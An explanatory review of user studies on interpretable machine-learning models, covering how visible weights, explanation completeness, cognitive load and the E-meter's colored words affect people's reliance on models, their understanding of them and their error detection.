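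The planned test, though, changes both the number of inputs and the visibility of the weights. In the paper's appendix, which also separates the two, showing the weights had effects in opposite directions in two experiments. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights ended up about $12,000 further from the model's price on typical apartments than people who did not (p = 0.016, where a value below 0.05 counts as significant). In the third, they ended up about $12,000 closer (p = 0.041), with a weight of advice of 0.64 against about 0.58 (p = 0.001). The researchers had not planned around these tests, so the results deserve less confidence, but they are reason enough not to conclude that visible weights have no effect on how closely people follow a model. The effect seems to be small and to depend on the procedure, perhaps on whether people have already committed to an estimate of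 their own.

### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The researchers invented it to exploit the large weight on bathrooms. The two-input model calculates:

$350,000 × 3 + $1,000 × 726 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would predict a price of $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom, so it adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms, which take up space a buyer would probably rather have as living room. In ordinary apartments, extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms, so a high price per bathroom causes little error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain in a 2018 version of the paper that the models ignore the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

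The apartment was invented and has no sale price, so nobody can say exactly how wrong the model was. But the study's other one-bedroom apartments of 750 to 788 square feet had sold for $649,000, $849,000 and $1,170,000, so this one seems very unlikely to have sold for $1.5 million.

The researchers measured error detection by how far people's own estimates were from the model's price. They had guessed that people who could see the weights would detect errors better, since they could question the $350,000 per bathroom, but these people stayed closer to the model's price of $1.5 million. Average estimates in the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who saw the weights were about $37,000 closer to the model than people who didn't, with a standard error of about $12,000 (both calculated from the published statistics). In the second experiment, where prices were a tenth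 as large, the difference was about $6,700, with a standard error of about $1,600.

These effects are small compared with a mistake of several hundred thousand dollars. They may understate how much visible weights raised people's estimates, because this measure counts an estimate $100,000 above the model's price the same as one $100,000 below it.

The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1,190,000. People who saw the weights made significantly larger errors on it than people who did not, in both experiments, and people with no model were more accurate than either group. Yet seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's price. Both results are possible if some people who saw the weights guessed above the model's price, because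 those estimates would be even further from the sale price than from the model's.

*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by another method. It compared decisions made with a black-box model and with interpretable ones, accounting for people's prior beliefs and measuring reliance against what would have been rational given the available information. Interpretable models could lead to over-reliance, and the amount varied between models that the researchers would have called equally interpretable.

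### The warning about unusual apartments

In the third experiment, however, when people had priced every apartment before seeing the model, those who saw its weights were no worse at correcting either of the two mistakes than those who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for the discrepancy:

- *Information overload.* The numbers on the screen may have drawn people's attention away from the apartment, so they missed the odd combination of rooms. By this the researchers mean a crowded display, and they distinguish it from load on working memory. In the third experiment, people had already studied each apartment without the model in view.
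- *Anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number that is already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's price on the screen. Those who could see the two weights guessed that price better, so on an overpriced apartment they had a higher number in front of them. People with hidden weights apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and guessed too low.

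The fourth experiment had 800 new participants, about 200 in each of four groups, and used only the two-input model. The researchers removed the simulation task, so participants no longer made a guess that could serve as an anchor. For the two unusual apartments, half of the participants got a warning that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. One was the three-bathroom apartment described earlier, and the other had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

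| Group | Average estimate, 726 sq ft (model: $1.516 million) | Average estimate, 350 sq ft (model: $1.14 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible weights, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden weights, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible weights, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden weights, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights gave estimates $110,000 higher on both apartments, and both differences were highly significant. Nobody had guessed the model's price, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole explanation.

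With the warning, the difference was no longer significant for either apartment, and the researchers conclude that it disappeared. The evidence that the warning cancelled the harm is good for the larger apartment, where the gap fell from $110,000 to nothing. The standard error of that change is roughly $43,000, judging from the published test statistics. The evidence is weak for the smaller apartment, where a gap of $50,000 remained and the $60,000 drop, with a similar standard error, could well be due to chance.

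### How well does overload explain the result?

The warning's success fits the overload explanation, but it also fits others. The warning combined a notice that the apartment was unusual with a request to act on that, so it would have helped both people who had overlooked the third bathroom and people who had seen it and accepted the model's price for it. The researchers did not track where people looked or ask them afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had, so they had no direct measure of attention. They acknowledge that they also collected no data on how people reasoned. Their abstract rightly hedges the explanation as "seemingly due to information overload".

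The researchers found no strong effect of the number of inputs on how well people corrected the model's mistakes, so they used only the two-input model in the fourth experiment. Showing just two weights and one constant still did harm there. If detail distracts people from the apartment, eight visible weights should distract them more than two, so the amount of information matters less than that explanation suggests.

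As evidence of overload, they point out that the group with eight visible weights did worst on typical apartments. It was the least accurate at guessing the model's prices, and its own estimates of sale prices were furthest from the model's and had the largest errors. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and the differences in sale-price errors were small, at most about 1% of the average price in the first experiment. Difficult arithmetic could explain the poor guesses about the model even if participants did look at the apartment.

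Another possibility is that people who see the weights adopt them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a hint of this in a small pilot for their third experiment. Participants priced each apartment, then saw the model and its price before moving on to the next. Those who saw a model with two visible weights soon began giving first estimates close to the model's price, before they had seen that price. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the rates of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot and were applying them on their own. The team considered this a problem for measuring the weight of advice and redesigned the experiment to prevent it.

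It could also explain the main result. A person who has learned from the model what a bathroom is worth can predict the model's prices and will find $1.5 million reasonable for an apartment with three bathrooms. But this explanation also has a weakness, because people who had adopted the model's rates should have stayed closer to its prices on typical apartments, and in the first experiment they did not.

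### Why better prediction can go with worse correction

Under either explanation, the two results are compatible because the two tasks require different knowledge. A person can predict the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment from the weights alone, but to see that the price is wrong, she needs to know something about apartments that the model leaves out, such as that a one-bedroom apartment rarely needs a third bathroom. The weights don't provide that knowledge, and they may make the price look justified by showing how to calculate it.

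Hiding the weights can even be useful, because the model's prediction may then surprise the user. If she expects the model to mark the apartment down for its layout and guesses $1.1 million, a prediction of $1.5 million gives her a reason to look again. If she had used visible weights to work out $1.5 million herself, the same prediction would only confirm her arithmetic.

This limits what we can conclude from a simulation task. A high score means a person knows what the model will do, which is what a rejected applicant needs to work out how to get accepted next time. Someone whose job is to overrule the model also needs to judge whether its predictions make sense. Visible weights can help with that too, if people have the time and a reason to look for faults. For example, the researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the model's weights that it overvalued bathrooms.

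### Confidence in the model's price

In the first two experiments, participants used five-point scales to rate their confidence in their guess of what the model would predict, in the model's prediction, and in their own estimate of the sale price for each test apartment.

The paper reports results only for confidence in the model's prediction, rated on a scale from sure that the model was wrong to sure that it was right. In the first experiment, people with two visible weights rated their confidence 0.25 points higher than people with eight hidden ones, a small effect of about 0.23 standard deviations. They did not follow the model any more closely. In the second experiment, the difference shrank to 0.07 standard deviations and was not significant.

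That rating is closer to a measure of trust than of self-reported understanding. Participants' confidence in their guesses of the model's price would be closer to the latter, because people who think they understand the model should expect to predict it well. Researchers could also compare that confidence with the actual error of the guesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have made their data public, but the paper does not include this comparison. Participants in these experiments did not rate how well they understood the model as a whole. The results therefore cannot support or refute the admissions study's conjecture that seeing a model's internals makes people doubt their understanding, even though the term "information overload" appears in discussions of both studies.

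### What participants could not try

Participants could not change an apartment's features and see how the predicted price changed. With an interactive tool, a person suspicious of the $1.5 million prediction could have removed two bathrooms and seen it fall by $700,000. That might have exposed the mistake, even with the weights hidden. It might equally have made her more familiar with the model's price for a bathroom and less likely to question it. These experiments can't show which would have happened. The paper also does not report how long people took, so the effect of visible weights on time can't be determined from it.

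The researchers suggest some partly interactive designs, such as hiding the weights until a user asks for them, or having people record their own estimate before they see the model. None of the experiments tested showing the weights on request. The third experiment gives some support for recording an estimate first, though it also had a shorter learning phase than the first two and no simulation task. The researchers also propose training a separate model to flag unusual cases. In the fourth experiment, the warning appeared on both badly priced apartments and no others, whereas a real detector would miss some mistakes and raise false alarms, which users might learn to ignore.

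The participants were also laypeople who were paid a flat fee and used a linear model in a single short session. Estate agents who knew the neighborhood might have recognized the third bathroom as implausible whatever else was on the screen. Researchers have since studied whether people find more errors when they can step through the written reasoning of language models.

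## A song recommender and the mental effort of fuller explanations

The admissions study and the house-price experiments both led researchers to suggest that visible internals can burden people, but neither measured mental effort. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) had already asked people to rate their mental effort in a study of a music recommender. The people who got the fullest explanation understood the recommender best, although the researchers had expected it to overload them.

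Everyone in the study read static explanations on paper. Each explanation showed some of the recommender's internals, so the study compares white-box explanations with one another and has no black-box group.

### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

Kulesza and colleagues describe explanations by their soundness, which is how truthful each part is about the system, and their completeness, which is how much of the system they cover. If the landlord tells an applicant only that a missed payment lowers their score by ten points, the explanation is sound but incomplete. If the landlord says that the model approves anyone who earns over $4,000 a month, the explanation is unsound, even if that rule matches most of the model's decisions.

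The recommender worked in two stages:

1. Each participant named five artists. The system searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening matched best, and picked 20 artists that these people often played.
2. It took the 25 most popular songs by each artist and ran them through 100 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a song, such as how loud or fast it is, that ends in a prediction of whether the listener will like it. The eight songs with the most support from the trees made the playlist.

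The 17 participants were 19 to 34 years old and had no background in computer science. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

| Group | Explanation of why the system chose a song | Similar listeners shown | Flow chart of the whole process | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 real trees | 15 | Yes | 4 |
| Medium on both | One simpler tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 | No | 5 |
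| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 real trees | 5 | No | 4 |
| Complete but unsound | A single feature, such as loudness | 15 | Yes | 4 |

Everyone also got a full list of the facts the recommender had about each song. All groups except the one given sound but incomplete explanations saw how certain the system was of each choice. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it.

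### What the listeners understood

The researchers counted each person's correct statements about the recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from the sound and complete group, and the highest score was 8.4. The complete but unsound group had the second-highest average. Most people who got the medium explanation scored near the bottom, as did most of the sound but incomplete group. The researchers had expected the medium explanation to be the best compromise.

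The scoring may have lowered the medium group's scores. Its members read that a single tree had chosen each song, but the researchers marked "a single path through a decision tree" as a wrong answer, so anyone who believed the explanation would have lost points for repeating it. This is a real drawback of an unsound explanation, but it is unrelated to mental effort.

People found the real trees hard to follow. Those who saw them expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for the others. One woman in the sound and complete group called the sheet "a little bit hard to look at" and kept leafing back through earlier sheets to find what the songs had in common.

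The groups that saw real trees looked at the flow chart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for the complete but unsound group, so Kulesza and colleagues also suspect that the trees distracted people from it. But half of the people who saw real trees never got a flow chart. If the average counts them as zero, the other half looked at it about 1.6 times on average, which doesn't suggest distraction.

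### Effort and trust when the explanation is too simple

Kulesza and colleagues measured effort with part of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from 1988. The index divides workload into mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration (*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, 2025). The researchers added up the ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration, each on a 21-point scale, and called the total the "cost" of an explanation. They measured the explanation's benefit with two questions about whether learning about recommenders was worth the time.

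The two groups with the most complete explanations found them the least demanding and the most beneficial. The group with sound but incomplete explanations had less to read, yet found them the most demanding. This is evidence that covering more of a system doesn't always make an explanation feel more demanding.

According to the paper's abstract, people experienced more mental demand when soundness was very low. The group given complete but unsound explanations fits that description, yet it had the best balance of benefits and costs. Both findings can be true if that group's effort and frustration were low enough to outweigh its mental demand, but readers cannot check because the paper does not print the average ratings. It reports only that this group's benefits minus costs were "more than three times as positive" as those of the two groups with less complete explanations. Such a ratio can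 mislead because it can be large even when the benefits hardly differ. For example, if one group rates benefits at 30 and costs at 12, and another rates them at 27 and 21, the first group's balance (18) is three times the second's (6).

An oversimplified explanation may take more thought because a person who hears eight different songs and reads each time that loudness was the reason has to work out how that could be true. One participant said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that", and wondered why the system ignored the song's energy.

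The complete but unsound group also trusted its explanations least. Participants rated whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, and the three lowest combined scores all came from this group. Its members were right to doubt the explanations' accuracy, but they also doubted their completeness, even though the explanations covered more of the system than the medium group's did. Participants apparently formed one overall impression, since their two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. These ratings measure trust in the explanation, not in the model.

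These results don't show that a *short* explanation takes more effort. The people with the one-feature sheets also had the flow chart, the certainty scores and all 15 similar listeners. Kulesza and colleagues criticize commercial recommenders that explain a song in a single sentence, but none of the groups got an explanation that was both brief and oversimplified.

### How much can 17 people show?

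Kulesza and colleagues call their study qualitative and report no significance tests. With four people in each of two groups, such a test would miss a difference of 1.5 standard deviations more than half the time, and that difference is three times the size of the illusion of explanatory depth.

If the explanations made no difference, a rough calculation suggests that one of the four groups would still take at least three of the top four places for understanding about 12% of the time. This figure counts a win by any group because the researchers had not predicted that the sound and complete group would do best. One group would take all three of the lowest places for trust by chance only about 3% of the time, so the trust result is more convincing. Both calculations make the evidence look stronger than it is, however, because they test patterns that stood out after the fact.

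The study can show that a full and faithful explanation doesn't have to overwhelm people with no technical background. It cannot establish how often such explanations overwhelm people or reliably rank the four explanations, and its claim about mental demand depends on ratings from four people.

*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) also supports the concern about soundness. In its controlled study of a system that recognizes activities in videos, users performed significantly worse with untruthful explanations than with accurate ones. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, a follow-up to the song study, reports that people understood a system 52% better when it explained its predictions and let them explain corrections back. The comparison was with a traditional learning system, so the gain may come from the explanations, the chance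 to act on them, or both.

### Counting the pieces of a chart

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, treat cognitive load as a quantity that software can estimate and limit before anyone sees the explanation. They start from two kinds of model that people can read as charts:

- A *sparse linear model* is a linear model that leaves out the less important inputs. A reader sees one bar per input.
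- A *generalized additive model* gives each input a curve instead of a weight. To predict a house price, it reads a value off each curve and adds them up. It can be more accurate, since a sixth room need not add as much to the price as a third, but the reader faces a grid of curves.

COGAM mixes the two. It keeps curves where they improve predictions most, replaces nearly straight ones with bars, and drops inputs that add little.

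To estimate the load, Abdul and colleagues count the pieces that a reader sees. Earlier research on graphs found that people tend to see a line as one piece until it changes direction. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and therefore three pieces. The formula is:

load = pieces of curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

The weights α and β express how much a straight-line graph or a bar counts compared with one piece of a curve. To estimate them, the researchers timed 305 people who each studied and memorized one of 27 versions of a house-price explanation.

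Assuming the paper uses natural logarithms, its results imply that each extra curve, with the usual three or four pieces, lengthened reading time by about 15%. Each straight-line graph added about 7% and each bar about 5%, which supports replacing curves with bars.

The reading times don't support counting the pieces within a curve, since for a given number of curves, more pieces went with slightly shorter times. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people process several pieces in a batch. The number of pieces also rose almost in step with the number of curves, which makes their effects hard to separate. One of the weights seems to be wrong. The paper gives β as 0.686, but its regression implies about 1.2. The smaller number matches the ratio of a bar to a straight-line graph, and using it makes charts with many bars look easier than the reading times suggest.

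### Trading load against accuracy

With this formula, the software can fit many versions of a model and plot each one's estimated load against its accuracy, or how closely its predictions match the true values on unseen cases. A designer then picks a version from the plot. Abdul and colleagues tried this on four datasets. In two, some mixed models were about as accurate as the full set of curves, and their load was as low as the sparse linear model's. In another, reducing the load also lowered accuracy.

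The simplified charts are truthful if an organization uses the simplified model to make the actual predictions, though the predictions will be somewhat less accurate. If a more complicated model makes the predictions and the organization still shows the simplified charts, users are in the same position as the listeners with the one-feature sheets.

### Easier to remember, harder to use

For the main experiment, Abdul and colleagues chose a favorable case, a mixed model of Boston house prices that was about as accurate as the full curves and had about as low an estimated load as the sparse linear model. Of 1,858 people who attempted the study, 398 passed a test of reading charts and went on. Each saw one of the three explanations and went through these steps:

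1. They studied the charts for as long as they liked, knowing that the charts would disappear.
2. They rated their mental effort from 1 to 7.
3. They redrew curves and reset bars from memory, then matched input names to charts.
4. They saw the charts again and answered questions about how much the price would change if one input changed by a given amount.

Brian Lim, one of the researchers, stresses in NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* that the team wanted to know how well people could remember an explanation, not only how easily they could read it.

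People took longer to study the full curves than either of the other explanations and redrew them less accurately. The mixed model did not differ significantly from the sparse linear one on either measure. Self-rated effort, however, did not differ significantly between the three groups. The average rating was 5.77 out of 7, so perhaps everyone found the task too demanding for the scale to show much difference. Each person also saw only one explanation and had nothing to compare it with.

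The order reversed on the questions about changed inputs. People with the full curves answered most accurately and people with the sparse linear model least accurately, with the mixed model in between. One reason is that the bars required more arithmetic. A reader can look up two values on a curve and compare them, whereas a bar gives a multiplier. One participant complained that this left "a large portion of the math" to the reader.

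Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations with lower cognitive load help people form more accurate mental models. Their results support this for what people could redraw from memory, which is partly a matter of how much there was to remember. They do not support it for predicting the model with its charts in view. (The paper also reports ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand, but it contradicts itself about which one people found easiest.)

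### Why time is not the same as effort

Abdul and colleagues calibrated their estimate of mental load to reading time. Many researchers use time this way because it is easy to record, but it is an ambiguous sign of load, as an experiment on decisions about university students illustrates.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether students would graduate or drop out. In each of 15 cases, participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some got no explanation, while the others got feature attributions, shown as colored highlighting in the table of student data, as a bar chart or as text. The analysis covers 283 people.

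| Explanation | Time for the final choice, compared with no explanation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times as long | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 2.1 to 4.9 |
| Text | 4.0 times as long | 2.7 to 5.9 |

These ratios are large, but the median final choice took only 5.9 seconds. The intervals for text and the bar chart overlap so much that the order of the two is uncertain. The researchers also tested both formats in a second round with a different AI system, so format may not be the only cause of the difference.

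All three formats conveyed the same kind of information, and Spillner and colleagues think much of the difference reflects the formats' length and complexity. Reading a paragraph takes longer than glancing at a colored cell, even if every sentence is easy. The researchers did not measure mental effort, so the ratios compare only time.

Motivation also affects how long people take. They spent 54% as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. Agreement leaves people less reason to read a bar chart, even though it doesn't make the chart easier to read. Many people hardly read the explanations. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. An explanation that overwhelms people could therefore take less time than an easy one, because they give up on it.

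Decisions that took longer were not more accurate either. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds. This difference is probably due in part to people spending longer on hard cases.

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, measured both time and workload and found that the two followed different patterns. Their 64 participants, all students of technical subjects, spent 30 minutes with a tool that listed small changes to a case that would flip a model's decision. One group could use sliders to control which inputs the tool changed. The tool set the sliders at random for a second group and kept the settings fixed for a third.

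| Group | Seconds per case | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 65 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| Random settings | 114 | 12.4 | 7.9 |
| User-controlled sliders | 52 | 14.6 | 12.8 |

People who controlled the sliders spent the least time per case and reported the highest mental demand and frustration. Those with random settings spent more than twice as long per case and reported the least frustration. Everyone had the same half hour, so time per case reflects how people divided that half hour between cases and has little to do with how hard they worked.

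People who could control the sliders showed no better objective understanding than people with fixed settings, and they rated their own understanding lower (3.0 against 4.3 out of 7). The tool did not show anyone how the model computed its decisions, so seeing the model's internals cannot explain the extra effort or the lower confidence.

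## An emotion meter that revealed how it scored each word

The experiments so far leave open whether seeing a model's internals takes more effort, or causes more doubt, than seeing only its output. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, compared the two using a system that estimated how positive or negative a text was. Participants wrote about an emotional experience from their past week, so they could judge better than anyone else whether the system was right.

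### Six hundred words and a gauge

The researchers trained their system, the E-meter, on 6,249 short entries by 164 users of a mood-tracking project, who had rated their own moods from −3 to 3. They kept only the 600 words that best predicted these ratings and fitted a linear model with one weight per word.

The model was weak. On entries it had not seen, it had an R² of 0.25, so it explained a quarter of the variation in people's moods. By one common measure, its errors were only about 13% smaller than if it had always guessed the average mood. It missed by an average of 16 points on the gauge's scale of 0 to 100.

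One version of the E-meter showed only a gauge, which updated after every word, filling and turning green for positive writing or emptying and turning red for negative writing. The other version also colored each word the model recognized, from green for positive to red for negative. Adding the colored words changed the explanation from black-box to white-box, although the colors show the weights only roughly. Both versions were interactive because people could change their text and watch the gauge move.

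The colors showed users mistakes that they couldn't see from the gauge. The model scored every word separately, so it counted "thrilled" as very positive when someone wrote "I was not thrilled". Its weights were also averages over many people, so they could be wrong for an individual. *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), a shorter paper on the same system, quotes a participant who complained, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green."

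Errors like these partly cancel out when the model adds up the weights, so the gauge can be about right even if several weights are wrong. But a person looking at the words sees every error. If the display colors 20 words in a text and each has a 5% chance of looking wrong to the writer, about 64% of texts will contain at least one apparent mistake.

### Twelve students and a theory that fell apart

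In the first study, twelve students thought aloud as they wrote at least 100 words. Six saw the colored words from the start. The other six saw only the gauge while they wrote, and afterward were given a button labeled "How was this rating calculated?", which they pressed to color the words. Two recordings had no sound, so the findings come from ten interviews.

Only half of the students who wrote with the gauge alone worked out how the system worked. One thought it might be responding to "tone in my voice" or moving at random. Another, Participant 10, called it inaccurate and untrustworthy. After seeing the colored words, this student correctly explained that the system went word by word and had rated "my best friend getting arrested" too positively because of "best friend".

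The button had the opposite effect on Participant 8, who had assumed that the gauge showed the ratio of positive to negative words. After seeing the colors, the student said, "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart."

The theory was partly right. The model scores words one at a time, but it gives some much more weight than others, so a single "angry" can outweigh several mildly positive words. In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), four of the twelve students saw a conflict between the colors and the gauge. One of them, Participant 6, was puzzled that the text was mostly green while the gauge was slightly negative, and then worked out that "upset" had lowered the total.

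So Participant 8 had good reason to lose confidence, because the colored words exposed a false belief that the gauge had not. Trying to explain a zipper similarly shows people that they don't know how it works. Participant 6 reached a better theory, but the interview quotations don't show Participant 8 doing so.

Some of the students' other objections were less justified. The model gave "I" a slightly negative weight, and several students thought the word should be neutral. Earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood, so the weight was statistically reasonable even though it looked like an error.

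Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of these reactions are. The students also never had to predict how the gauge would rate a new text, so the researchers had to judge their understanding from what they said.

### When the gauge missed

The second study had 41 participants from Mechanical Turk. The published statistics imply that 23 saw only the gauge and 18 also saw the colored words. Afterward, everyone rated the E-meter's accuracy from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate).

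They also rated, on seven-point scales, how positive their writing was and how positive the E-meter's reading was. Springer and Whittaker call the distance between these two ratings expectation violation. If a person rates their text 1 (strongly negative) and the E-meter's reading 3 (slightly negative), the expectation violation is 2.

With the gauge alone, people who reported a larger miss almost always rated the system less accurate. The correlation was −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. With the colored words, it was only −0.18 and not statistically significant. The researchers summarized the difference in a regression:

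perceived accuracy = 6.991 − 1.736V − 1.406W + 1.057VW

V is the expectation violation, and W is 1 for people who saw the colored words and 0 for people who did not. Seeing the words changes perceived accuracy by −1.406 + 1.057V, which is zero when V is about 1.33. The colored words lowered perceived accuracy when V was below that point and raised it when V was above. When the gauge matched a person's own view exactly (V = 0), the equation predicts a rating of 6.99 without the colored words and 5.59 with them.

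In two rows of the published table, however, the p-value doesn't match the coefficient and standard error, and each p-value fits the other row instead. V has a coefficient of −1.736 and a standard error of 0.601, which would give a p-value of about 0.006, but the table lists one below 0.0001. W has a coefficient of −1.406 and a standard error of 0.198, which would give a p-value far below 0.0001, but the table lists 0.007.

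The standard errors suggest what went wrong. The coefficient of V is the slope for people who saw only the gauge, and the coefficient of VW is the difference between the two groups' slopes. A difference between two independent estimates can't be more precise than either of them, so the standard error for V can't be larger than the 0.441 listed for VW and must be 0.198 rather than 0.601.

Most likely, the coefficients and standard errors of V and W are in each other's rows, and the equation should read:

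perceived accuracy = 6.991 − 1.406V − 1.736W + 1.057VW

Unlike the printed version, this version fits the p-values and agrees with the two correlations, which the paper reports separately. With the correction, the effect of the words changes direction at 1.64 instead of 1.33.

| Expectation violation | Effect of colored words, as printed | Effect with the rows corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
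| 1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 2 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +1.8 | +1.4 |

The practical conclusion is the same either way, because V can only be a whole number. People who saw the colored words thought the system was less accurate when the gauge was within one point of their own view, and more accurate when it was off by two or more points.

The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After the correction, the loss when the gauge matches exactly is 1.7 points, with a standard error of 0.6. A rough reconstruction from the published statistics gives standard errors of about 0.5 for the gain at a two-point miss and 0.9 at a three-point miss, so neither gain is statistically significant. The data do support the weaker claim that people's accuracy ratings depended less on the gauge when they could see the words (p = 0.022).

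Springer and Whittaker think the highlighted words reassured people when the gauge didn't match their expectations, by showing them that the system was at least doing something sensible. One participant wrote that it got several things wrong but "did a good job on the whole". However, *What Are You Hiding?* also notes that the accuracy rating covered the highlighting as well as the gauge. People may simply have given the gauge's total less weight because they were also judging dozens of colored words, whether or not those words reassured them.

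Seventeen of the 41 participants said they had changed their writing to influence the gauge, so some may have edited until they agreed with the rating. Adding these reports to the regression made no detectable difference.

Springer and Whittaker treat the loss of perceived accuracy as a harm, and it is one for a company that wants people to keep using its product. But the lower rating was a more accurate judgment of how well the system works in general. The system explained only a quarter of the variation in mood, yet gauge-only users whose ratings happened to match the system's gave it almost full marks.

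### Doubting the meter or doubting oneself

Seeing a model's internals can make people doubt the model or doubt their own understanding of it. These doubts are easy to confuse, but one can occur without the other. One participant who saw the colored words doubted the system because they understood it, and wrote, "I disliked that it cannot understand context." Participant 8, however, was unsure how the system worked.

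The regression measures only people's doubt about the system, so it can't explain why self-ratings didn't rise with test scores in the admissions study, or why they fell after a test in a later experiment with a loan-risk model. In these first two studies, only the interviews address people's doubts about their own understanding, and the clearest example comes from a single student.

In a third study, from the doctoral thesis *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, Springer (2019) asked people directly about their understanding. The 53 participants each wrote two texts with the gauge. At three points in each text, the software paused the writing and colored the words. Participants looked for as long as they liked, then rated how the display had changed their understanding, from "strongly decreased" to "strongly increased".

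Most people said the first viewing improved their understanding. Later viewings more often made no difference, and very few people ever said their understanding had decreased. This is evidence against the idea that seeing internals generally makes people doubt themselves, at least when the internals are as simple as colored words. By the end, 52 of the 53 people could correctly describe how the system worked.

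No group saw only the gauge, so the study can't show how much of this understanding came from the colors. Asking people right after an explanation whether it helped may encourage them to say yes. A person who gives up a wrong theory and ends up confused, as Participant 8 seems to have done, might reasonably report either an increase or a decrease in understanding.

Springer also recorded how long people looked at the colored words. Each additional point of expectation violation lengthened the viewing by about 7%, so the largest possible violation, three points, lengthened it by about 23%. The effect was statistically significant but small. If the software recorded times in milliseconds, as the published figures suggest, a typical viewing lasted about four seconds, and even the largest violation added less than one second.

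### Should the internals wait until someone asks?

Participant 11, one of the students who pressed the button to color the words, tried to press it again. When told that it had nothing more to show, the student said "Damn it" and asked for bullet points on why the system worked as it did. Springer and Whittaker took this as a model for explanations in general.

They propose progressive disclosure, in which a system starts with a simple display and reveals more detail each time the user asks. The idea comes from early office software, which hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. An E-meter built this way would first show only the gauge. Pressing the button once would show a sentence about how the system weighs words, and pressing it again would color only the most influential words. Further presses would color the remaining words and describe the training data.

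The proposal is meant to address complaints about too much detail. In another study in *Progressive Disclosure*, 74 people wrote one text with the gauge alone and one with the colored words, in random order. Before using either version, they expected the one with colored words to be slightly more accurate (4.57 versus 4.24 on a seven-point scale). Afterward, exactly half preferred each version. Thirteen participants called the coloring distracting, and one wanted to be able to turn it off.

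But participants also rated their workload after each version, using the NASA Task Load Index, and the average ratings were almost identical. Because everyone rated both versions, the data rule out a large average difference. The comparison gave no sign that seeing the model's internals added to people's workload. Springer and Whittaker suggest that a more sensitive measure, taken while people write, might give a different result. Colored words are easier to take in than eight numerical weights, so the finding may not apply to denser explanations.

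Nearly a quarter of the people who preferred the gauge alone gave a mistaken reason. They said that it took the context of their writing into account, but it used the same model as the other version. Someone who believes this has no reason to press a button for more detail, so an explanation available only on request would leave the mistake uncorrected. Springer and Whittaker acknowledge that designers need to expose and counteract such false beliefs.

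Waiting until users ask for an explanation doesn't prevent confusion either. Participant 8's theory no longer held after they pressed the button. The researchers also prompted that request by adding the button at the end of the session, so the interviews show little about when people would ask for an explanation on their own.

Springer's third study suggests showing the internals early. Participants could not choose when to see the colored words, and they reported learning most from the first viewing. The thesis recommends showing internals when people start using a system and again when it violates their expectations. But *Progressive Disclosure* (Whittaker and Springer, 2020), a journal article that combines four E-meter studies, concludes that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first. None of the four studies compared progressive disclosure with showing everything at once, so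 the proposal is a design idea that they inspired but did not test.

In *What Are You Hiding?*, Springer and Whittaker make a related but riskier proposal, that software could detect when it has violated a user's expectations and reveal its internals only then. If the regression is right, the software would show the colored words when the rating seems wrong, which is when they make the system look better, and hide them when the rating seems right, which is when they would make it look worse. Users would think more highly of the system in both cases, but they would not necessarily judge it more accurately.

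*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) did test progressive disclosure, but for explanations of training data. Its 32 participants read either a summary or a detailed description of the data behind a real-estate recommendation tool. Some saw all of it at once and others saw it in steps. The detailed version increased cognitive load, but people preferred it and rated their understanding higher. Revealing the information in steps did not effectively reduce the load, although it made people feel they had learned more.

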